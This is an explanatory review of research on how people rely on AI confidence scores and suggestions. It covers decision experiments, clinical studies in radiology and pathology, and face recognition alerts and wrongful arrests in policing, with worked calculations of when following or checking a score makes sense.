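Showing people a model's probabilities has often had less effect than designers hope. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on two kinds of problem in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first experiment, 100 people had to infer the missing panel in visual puzzles. People without AI help solved 24.6%. Four other groups saw an AI's answers, which were right 60% of the time, and solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that also saw the AI's probabilities for each option did best, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. With only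 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated that following a simple rule would have solved 69.5% of the same puzzles, 9 percentage points more than the people who saw the probabilities. The rule was to accept the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise to keep the participant's answer.

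| | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| The rule | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The rule corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people did. It still did better overall because it rejected far fewer right answers, so people lost those 9 points through under-reliance. The researchers built the rule after the experiment and tested it on the same responses, which probably overstates its performance.

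The second experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and people who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. The AI's accuracy was again fixed at 60%, so both groups would have done better by accepting all its answers. Explanations written by the AI helped much more than probabilities on these questions, but not on the visual puzzles.

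Making the probabilities more accurate may not change much either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration had cut the model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but groups shown different versions of the forecasts reported about the same trust. A further experiment on loan decisions gave the same result.

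People's choices followed the forecasts significantly more closely only when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks, a stated probability *p* has the psychological weight

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used 0.71 for γ, a value fitted to people in the United States. With that value, people underweight very high probabilities and overweight very low ones, treating 90% as if it were 79% and 10% as if it were 17%. Pushing the displayed numbers towards the extremes counteracts this, but the numbers, taken literally, are then no longer calibrated. The experiment measured how closely choices followed the forecasts, and following them more closely doesn't guarantee better choices.

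Nizri and colleagues describe similar results from earlier experiments. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a model's real performance. The scores were not enough to improve the decisions people made with the model, partly because people also need knowledge that makes up for the model's errors. Rechkemmer and Yin reported in 2022 that scores on individual predictions affected trust very little, and that the model's stated and observed accuracy affected it more.

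Even people experienced at a task may pay little attention to a score. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. Each team agreed on its own answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. A researcher watched recordings and noted the reasons for each decision. Teams cited confidence scores in only 2.2% of decisions, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time. They relied much more on agreement between the systems and on their own knowledge.

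One question shows why the scores were a poor guide. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different developers had built the systems, and nobody had put their scores on a common scale. Any organisation that buys two AI products may have the same problem, since a 90 in one need not mean the same as a 90 in the other.

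The quiz teams still made good use of the AI, answering 42.8% of the questions correctly on their own and 81.7% after seeing the suggestions. Gor and colleagues put over-reliance at 1.7% and under-reliance at 3.9%, but under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the two systems' suggestions matched a team's wrong answer. The players had several rounds to learn about the systems, unlike someone seeing a score for the first time.

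### Rejecting a confident accusation

A high-confidence score can also make people reject the AI's judgment. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people read short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, some of which contained lies. A fictitious AI lie detector rated each account from −50 (confident it was a lie) to +50 (confident it was true), and participants then rated it on the same scale. The detector was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others.

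The more confident the accurate detector was that someone was lying, the further people moved away from its verdict. The researchers had expected people to stay closest to the detector when it was most confident. On average, people shifted its verdicts of lying 19 points towards truth, but shifted its verdicts of truth only 5 points towards lying.

Part of this pattern could come from how the study measured disagreement. Someone who cautiously halved every score would move 5 points from −10 but 22.5 points from −45, even if they ignored the AI's confidence. Halving would affect verdicts of truth in the same way, but for those the size of the shift did not vary significantly with confidence. People seem to have been especially reluctant to endorse a confident accusation. Loconte and colleagues point to the social cost of calling someone a liar and a general habit of assuming others are honest.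 Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also tended to move further from its verdicts.

The adjustments made the judgments worse when the detector was accurate. That detector had an AUROC of 90% by itself, while the people who used it reached 76%. People who used the inaccurate detector reached 57%, which was not significantly different from the detector's 54% by itself.

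The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was right no more often than a low-confidence one, and participants had no reason to give it extra weight. But they lost a great deal of accuracy by departing from verdicts that were right 89% of the time. They also faced no consequences if a liar went undetected, whereas a claims handler or detective under pressure to catch liars might be more inclined to conclude that someone is lying.

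### When nothing is flagged

An alarm affects people both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Researchers who study warning systems often call responding to an alarm "compliance" and relaxing when there is none "reliance". The students in Skitka's simulated flights did both, following the aid's wrong recommendations and missing events it didn't announce.

A reviewer who checks only the outputs flagged by an AI score soon discovers how many flags are false alarms and may start to ignore them, but never sees the errors that went unflagged. With everyday experience, the reviewer's trust in unflagged outputs can therefore keep growing while trust in the flags declines.

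The experiments with confidence labels and scores put a signal on every answer, so they provide little evidence about how people treat answers without one. Research on fact-checking provides more, because fact-checkers can label only a small share of what circulates online. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while another saw six of the twelve false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the marked headlines, but the second group rated the unmarked headlines, including the other six false ones, as more accurate than the first group did.

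Pennycook and colleagues show that this inference can be perfectly logical. Suppose a reader thinks that a headline has a probability *p* of being true, and that fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all headlines and never make mistakes. A true headline never gets a warning, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − *c*. After seeing no warning, the reader should believe the headline with probability

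*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

If *p* is 50%, a reader who thinks *c* is 20% raises their belief to 56%, and a reader who thinks *c* is 80% raises theirs to 83%. Both readers reason correctly, but at least one of them is wrong about how much the fact-checkers examine.

The same reasoning applies to the office in the earlier example, where one in 15 unflagged outputs was wrong. Staff there are right to trust an unflagged output more than an average one. But someone who believes the software catches 95% of errors, when it actually catches 75%, will expect only one error in about 70 unflagged outputs. Staff therefore need to know what share of errors the software actually catches.

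Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. They asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share, and showed one group false headlines marked "FALSE" and some true ones marked "TRUE". The "TRUE" mark made it clear that an unmarked headline had not been checked. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

This remedy should also work for a tool that looks up legal citations, because some citations go unchecked and the tool can mark them as unchecked. It works less well for hallucination scores, because the software scores every output and there are no unscored ones to mark. A "verified" tick on low-risk outputs would only repeat the score in a more reassuring form.

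A later study, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), found a similar pattern with labels that identify AI-generated images, whether or not the claims they illustrate are true. When some images carried these labels, people were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled images. The paper suggests the implied truth effect as one possible explanation. People may have thought that the platform would label everything false, which would mean they mistook a label about an image's origin for one about a claim's truth.

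No one has shown that the effect is as strong among professionals reviewing AI output. A pharmacist or a lawyer has a duty to check, unlike people scrolling through headlines, who have little reason to. But professionals have a stronger practical reason to treat an unflagged output as checked, because it saves them work.

### When following a score is a bias

A person who accepts a wrong output because it had a high score isn't necessarily biased. If outputs marked 95% are right 95% of the time, someone who accepts all of them will be wrong one time in 20. An experimenter who looks only at those errors will take them for automation bias, even if no better strategy was available.

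A fairer test compares people with the best use they could have made of their information. Let *h* be the chance that a person is right alone and *a* the chance that the AI is right, and assume that their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the AI is

*a*(1 − *h*) / (*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)).

In the logic-puzzle experiment, *a* was 50% and *h* was about 26%, which gives 74%. The labels carried so little information overall that an average participant with no special insight into a puzzle should have accepted the advice whatever its label. That participant would have followed all the wrong advice but still got half the puzzles right, roughly twice as many as alone. Someone who had clearly worked out the solution would have been right to keep it, and most people who began with the right answer did keep it.

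Participants could not have known how poor the labels were, though. Fregosi and colleagues had kept wrong advice and mismatched labels out of the first three puzzles to avoid discouraging them. It was reasonable for participants to take "low confidence" at face value, and the fault lay more in the indicator than in its users.

The experiments use very different standards, and their participants could not always have met them.

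| Experiment | Standard of comparison | Could participants have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka's simulated flights | Gauges and a map that were always right | Yes, by looking at them |
| Fregosi and colleagues | The right answer to each puzzle | No, unless they solved every puzzle |
| Steyvers and colleagues | The model's own probabilities | No, because they never saw them |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | A rule based on the displayed probabilities | Perhaps, but nobody told them the rule |
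| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | The AI's accuracy alone | Yes, by accepting every answer |
| Nizri and colleagues | Choices that track the forecasts | Yes, but tracking them isn't always wise |
| Loconte and colleagues | The lie detector alone | Yes, by copying its verdicts |
| Gor and colleagues | Perfect hindsight | No |

Skitka's experiment gives the strongest case for calling the behaviour a bias, because students only had to look at the instruments. In the other experiments, judged against what participants could have achieved, the main problem was often under-reliance. People rejected correct answers on the LSAT questions and moved away from an accurate lie detector. So the evidence doesn't show that the public generally trusts AI scores too much.

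Whether to check an output also depends on how much harm an error would do. If *q* is the chance that the output is wrong, a check is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the loss from letting an error through and *C* is the effort of a check that would catch it, in the same units. In the office example, one in 15 unflagged outputs is wrong. If a check takes five minutes, it is worthwhile when an undetected error would waste more than 75 minutes of work. It is sensible to skip the check on a restaurant recommendation, but the same low score doesn't justify skipping it for a dose of warfarin or a citation in a court filing.

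None of the experiments with AI scores measured this decision to check. They recorded whether people accepted an answer, and mostly gave them nothing to consult except their own knowledge. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found the same gap in the wider research on wrong answers from chatbots. They distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it. Nearly every study they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or verification directly. Measuring only reliance does not distinguish a person who never doubted a wrong answer from one who checked it and missed the error.

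Each of those failures needs a different remedy. Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings about possible errors had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. A general warning doesn't help people choose which answers to check. At best it makes them more suspicious of every answer, including the correct ones.

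## How clinicians use AI scores and advice

Unlike the people in those experiments, clinicians have trained for years in the task and can look again at the X-ray, the slide or the patient's notes. Many studies test how they respond to AI advice, such as a suggested diagnosis, when some of it is wrong. Fewer studies show clinicians a risk or confidence score, and only those test a reliability indicator directly. The studies of wrong advice are still relevant because they show how far clinicians follow an AI whose output they could check.

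### Wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The researchers had simulated the suggestions, but the radiologists thought they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

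| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the middle column as the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, so it isn't necessarily their normal accuracy. The fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly by themselves, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. At 75%, the figures are about 5 and 55.

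An AI can also mislead clinicians when it marks nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. Missing a cancer because the AI did not mark it is an omission error, like those Skitka's students made when their aid gave no alert. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

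Experience protected readers more fully in a study of brain scans. For *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read 20 scans with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. The software, which was in routine use, had made real errors in ten of the scans, marking a harmless structure as an aneurysm in each.

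Without the software, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the spot it wrongly marked as an aneurysm was not one. With the software, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. But the inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software, finding all the real aneurysms with it and 69% without it.

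Three experts are too few to rule out a modest effect. The difference in tasks may also explain why they did better than the experts in the mammography experiment. A neuroradiologist can follow a vessel through the scan and see that a supposed aneurysm is only a loop, while choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgment. Neither study tested this explanation.

Two readers in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a spot the software marked for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Teaching doctors about automation bias would do little to prevent unnecessary scans ordered for that reason, because these doctors already doubt the AI's finding. Many readers also assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed.

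### How much weight pathologists gave the AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires.

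The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. With no time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But in 38 of the 560 readings with AI, the AI's prediction was wrong and the answer changed from correct to wrong, while in only 29 the prediction was right and the answer changed from wrong to correct. Both results are possible because an estimate can improve by ten points without crossing the 25% line, or cross it after moving by only two.

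Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation-bias rate of about 7%. The 560 readings include many in which the AI was right and couldn't have caused this error, so the rate among readings in which it was wrong must be higher. But some experts might have changed their answers on a second look even without AI, and the experiment can't show how many because no group did a second reading without it.

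The study also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. If a person's first estimate is *I*, the AI's estimate is *A* and the person's final estimate is *F*, the weight given to the advice is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and then says 30% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the readings, the AI's weight was 0.44 and the weight of the pathologists' own earlier estimates was 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.48 with a ten-second countdown running and 0.41 without it. The countdown made changes from right to wrong more serious, with a mean error of 28 points instead of 19, but not more frequent. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI somewhat less.

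If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, the best policy is to average them, giving each a weight of 0.5, so a weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily a bias. It is more worrying that pathologists still moved towards the AI's estimates when those were poor, although by less. They needed a way to tell good estimates from poor ones, which a reliability score is supposed to provide.

### When clinicians see a score

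Dratsch suggested a similar safeguard, which is to show the probability of each output (Medical Xpress, 2023). However, a wrong probability can mislead doctors just as a wrong suggestion can.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had 20 radiology residents, doctors training to be radiologists, each read 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Every report came with a short AI interpretation and the line "AI estimated malignancy risk" followed by a percentage. A language model wrote the cases and estimates, and two radiologists checked them. Half the estimates that residents saw were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

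Residents chose the correct management, such as a biopsy or a routine check the following year, in 84.0% of evaluations when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of the drop came from residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the estimate for a cancer was falsely reassuring, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of residents in their fourth and fifth years fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

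Some residents followed an estimate that conflicted with their own reading of the case. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that when residents put a case in the right BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of evaluations (about 18 of 93). The change is inferred, because nobody recorded the residents' plans before they saw the estimate, and some might have chosen the wrong plan anyway. The comparison between right and wrong estimates is stronger evidence, because residents saw a randomly chosen version of each case.

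The researchers conclude that trainees think independently when they classify a case but defer to the AI when they decide what to do. As support, they report that residents chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. That figure is inconsistent with their own totals. When the estimates were wrong, residents chose the right plan in 101 of 150 evaluations but the right category in only 93. They must therefore have paired a wrong category with the right plan more often than the reverse, and in at least 26 evaluations if the 19.4% reported for the reverse is correct. The study shows that wrong estimates led junior residents to choose the wrong plan, but not that the estimates influenced their plans more than their classifications.

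The residents also had less confidence in wrong estimates, giving them a median rating of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for right ones. Among junior residents, the median for wrong estimates was 3. So doctors may act on a number even when they doubt it.

A malignancy risk is an unusual indicator because it combines the AI's answer with its confidence in that answer. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that showed the two separately. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue with and without AI. The AI display gave a diagnosis, a confidence percentage and a label of "high" or "low" confidence. The percentage came from the gap between the model's two most probable diagnoses, so a low score meant that their probabilities were close.

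The pathologists recognised 88.8% of invasive cancers with AI, up from 82.7% without it. They still missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings, and in 19 of those the AI had also been wrong. These 19 readings came from six slides, all labelled "low". The label was therefore a good warning on these slides, but less experienced pathologists still accepted some of the AI's most serious misdiagnoses.

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists didn't take the score into account, but the evidence for that is thin. The same pathologist had found the cancer without AI in only five of the 19 readings. Several of the slides had crushed or badly angled tissue, so a pathologist who noticed the warning might still have had no better answer. The study also found more under-reliance than its title suggests. In 15 other missed cancers, the AI's diagnosis was right but the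 pathologist chose a less serious one. Twelve of those AI diagnoses carried the "high" label.

### More confidence without much more accuracy

A score can also make clinicians more confident in answers they don't change. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents assess 223 breasts on mammograms. Four weeks later, the residents saw their original answers alongside an AI suspicion level of none, low, medium or high, and could revise the BI-RADS category and their confidence.

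The residents changed the category in 9.7% of readings. Their confidence rose in 16.7% of readings and fell in 2.6%. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance. Agreement improved more for breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for category 4 or 5. The share of these that residents also placed in category 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

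In 325 readings, residents changed their confidence but not the category. They attributed 271 of these changes (83.4%) to trusting the AI over their initial judgment, and only 18 to the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. The wording of the options may have inflated the first figure. Residents had to choose between those two reasons and "other/unclear", so someone who was reassured that the AI agreed had no better option than trust. It is reasonable to become more confident when a good second reader agrees, but residents' agreement with the experts barely changed, which suggests that much of the extra confidence wasn't justified.

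Also, no group did the second reading without AI, and people may feel surer about any case they see twice. Like the logic-puzzle experiment, these three studies had no group that saw the AI's output without its score, so they can't show whether the score itself helped.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general tendency to over-rely on AI. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The collection held 324 cases, and in one part of the experiment 159 radiologists each read 60 of them, 15 in each condition, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with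 Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Yet seeing its probabilities didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their own probabilities towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

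Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists give the AI less weight than its accuracy deserves ("automation neglect"), which by itself would only waste part of the benefit. They also treat the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, even though both come from the same X-ray, and this can make their judgment worse than it would have been without AI.

A simplified calculation shows how the errors combine. Let *D* be the factor by which a radiologist's own reading raises the odds of disease, *A* the factor for the AI's reading and *w* the weight the radiologist gives the AI. Then

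final odds = initial odds × *D* × *A*^*w*.

Suppose that 10% of such patients have the disease (odds of 1 to 9) and that each reading raises the odds ninefold. If the readings are independent, giving the AI full weight (*w* = 1) produces the right answer, odds of 9 to 1 or a 90% chance of disease. But if the AI has only detected the same shadow that the radiologist saw, its reading adds no information, and the right answer is 50%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight arrives at 75% in both cases, which is too low if the readings are independent and too high if the AI only detected the same shadow. So a doctor can give an AI too little weight in general and still be misled by it in particular cases.

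This finding is compatible with the mammography experiment because the two studies measured reliance differently. Dratsch and colleagues counted how often radiologists made errors when the AI's advice was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' judgments, whether the AI was right or wrong, with the best judgments they could have made from the information. The same radiologist could look over-reliant by the first measure and under-reliant by the second.

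The displays also differed. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested category, which they could copy, while Agarwal's saw probabilities that they had to combine with their own impressions. The results suggest that a middling probability can do harm. It contains little information and should barely change a confident radiologist's mind, but radiologists who were already confident did worse with AI help. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly.

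### Doctors using language models

In radiology, the clinician can usually check a marked spot by looking at it. A diagnosis that a language model suggests from a long case history is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases using ordinary reference sources, with or without GPT-4, a 2023 model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

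The physicians therefore didn't benefit from a model that outperformed them. They may have given it poor instructions, stuck to their first ideas or rejected correct suggestions they disagreed with, but the trial didn't test these explanations. Newer models are much more capable, but the result shows that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make its users more accurate.

Another trial in the same review tested how wrong advice from a language model affected 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received the model's normal suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though consulting the model was optional. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't fully protect the physicians.

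Such errors may have more to do with how doctors respond to advice in general than with automation. The review also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If doctors do respond this way to advice in general, a wrong second opinion from a colleague could mislead them just as much.

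### What high error rates can show about clinics

In these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than most clinical software would be. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and the risk estimates were wrong in half of the breast-imaging cases. Researchers use such high error rates because if an AI made an error in one mammogram out of 100, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 to encounter 12 errors.

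Such experiments can show that clinicians are capable of following wrong advice, and can compare groups such as junior and senior doctors. They can't show how much harm the advice does in a clinic, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much it helps when it is right. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *g* the accuracy gained from right advice and *d* the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The overall change in accuracy is

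(1 − *e*)*g* − *ed*,

so the AI helps overall as long as *e* is below *g*/(*g* + *d*).

For the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, *g* + *d* is about 60 points, but the results don't show how much of that is *g* and how much is *d*. If these radiologists would have been right 60% of the time without the AI, it would help overall as long as fewer than a third of its suggestions were wrong. If they would have been right 75% of the time, that limit would drop to about 8%. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

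It is also unclear whether doctors would follow wrong advice equally often in a clinic. They might follow it less often because real patients could suffer and the doctors would be accountable, or more often because people tend to check an AI less carefully when it is nearly always right. A test set full of obvious errors could also make participants unusually suspicious.

Whether errors are rare also depends on what one counts. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose that software detects 95% of them and wrongly marks 10% of people who don't have one. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly mark 19 and wrongly mark 98. The software would be right about roughly nine patients in ten, but most of its marks would be wrong. Kim and colleagues make the same general point about uncommon conditions. A test set in which half the marked scans are wrong may therefore be realistic, but one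 in which half the unmarked scans contain a missed aneurysm would not be.

### Evidence from routine care

Large trials in routine care measure the combined effect of good and bad advice. The best one reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. If radiologists had been missing many more cancers because the AI hadn't marked them, that rate should have been higher with AI. The result applies to one AI system in one national programme, and the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

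How often clinicians accept AI results may also change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but 12% by the second year.

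This could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust an accurate tool, or that they had stopped checking it properly. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which. If 15% of the positive results were false throughout, for example, the radiologists would have started by rejecting too many and ended by accepting some false ones. The averages also hide that some radiologists rejected half the positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans almost doubled over the period, which may have left less time for checking, though mortality didn't change. The 97% agreement on negative results is even harder to interpret, because most scans show no clot and nobody would notice a clot that both the AI and the radiologist had missed.

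Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills clinicians need to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, before and after their centres introduced AI that detects growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the decline.

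## Match scores and citation checks in policing and legal work

A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding can often settle the question by looking at the scan again. This is less useful for a detective who doubts a face match, because if the software has found a lookalike, the two faces will still look alike. Exposing the error takes evidence from outside the photographs, such as a time card or a bank record. Legal citations pose a similar problem, because an invented case can look just like a real one until somebody tries to find the judgment.

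### What a match score measures

Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers called a template and measures how close two templates are. Some products display the result as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, explains the process in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over an arrest in Florida.

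The score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person, because that probability also depends on how many faces the software searched. Let *N* be the number of images of other people in the database and *f* the share of them that resemble the culprit closely enough to reach a given score. Let *d* be the chance that the culprit's own picture is in the database and reaches that score. The share of such matches that are correct is then roughly

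*d* / (*d* + *Nf*).

FACES, the database used in the Florida case, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose one image in a million reaches a given match score by chance. About 38 pictures of other people would then reach that score. If the culprit's picture reached it too, only about 2.5% of the matches at that score would be correct, compared with 99.9% in a database of 1,000 images. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong, however high the score.

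The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. The real share depends on the software and the photograph, and grainy pictures make errors more likely. The top-ranked face is also more likely to be the culprit than the others, since the culprit's own picture should usually score highest.

Even a correct match doesn't show that the person committed the crime. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the case of Nick, a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville. Someone had taken his photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. Face recognition software correctly identified Nick as the man in the photographs, and officers arrested him for messages that another man had written. Even a perfect match score would not have helped, because the officers needed to find out who had sent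 the messages.

### Western Australia's live trial

Police in Western Australia tested face recognition in public places from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Software compared the faces of passers-by on camera with a list of people the police were looking for, and raised an alert when a match score passed a set threshold. The Eurasia Review opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports figures the police released during the trial. The final figures are in Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

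| | During the trial | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | More than 905,000 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of scans | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police publish the share of scans that trigger an incorrect alert, about one in 153,000, and describe it as evidence of high accuracy. Passers-by can use that figure to judge their risk of being wrongly flagged in a scan. But an officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is nearly 5,000 times higher. Because that share is based on only nine errors, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.8%.

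The share of alerts that are wrong would also vary from place to place, because it depends on what proportion of the crowd is wanted. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, far fewer per face than elsewhere. If incorrect alerts occurred at the same rate per face throughout the trial, one or two of those 15 would have been wrong, or about 10%, compared with 2.7% at the other locations. The police don't give the actual number of incorrect alerts at the show.

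They also don't say how many people on the list walked past without triggering an alert. They say they used a high threshold, which reduces incorrect alerts but misses more wanted people.

The police say that an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest, and that an officer may speak to the person to confirm who they are. This check is quick and uses information from outside the photographs. It is also easier than the task in the American cases below, because the police already knew whom they were looking for. In those cases, detectives had a picture of an unknown person, and the software supplied the suspect. The Australian error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often such searches go wrong.

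### Richardson, Dillon and Lipps

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store parking lot and then learned it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and that time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

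The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it is "incorrect to assume" the technology was the deciding factor in the arrest. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up.

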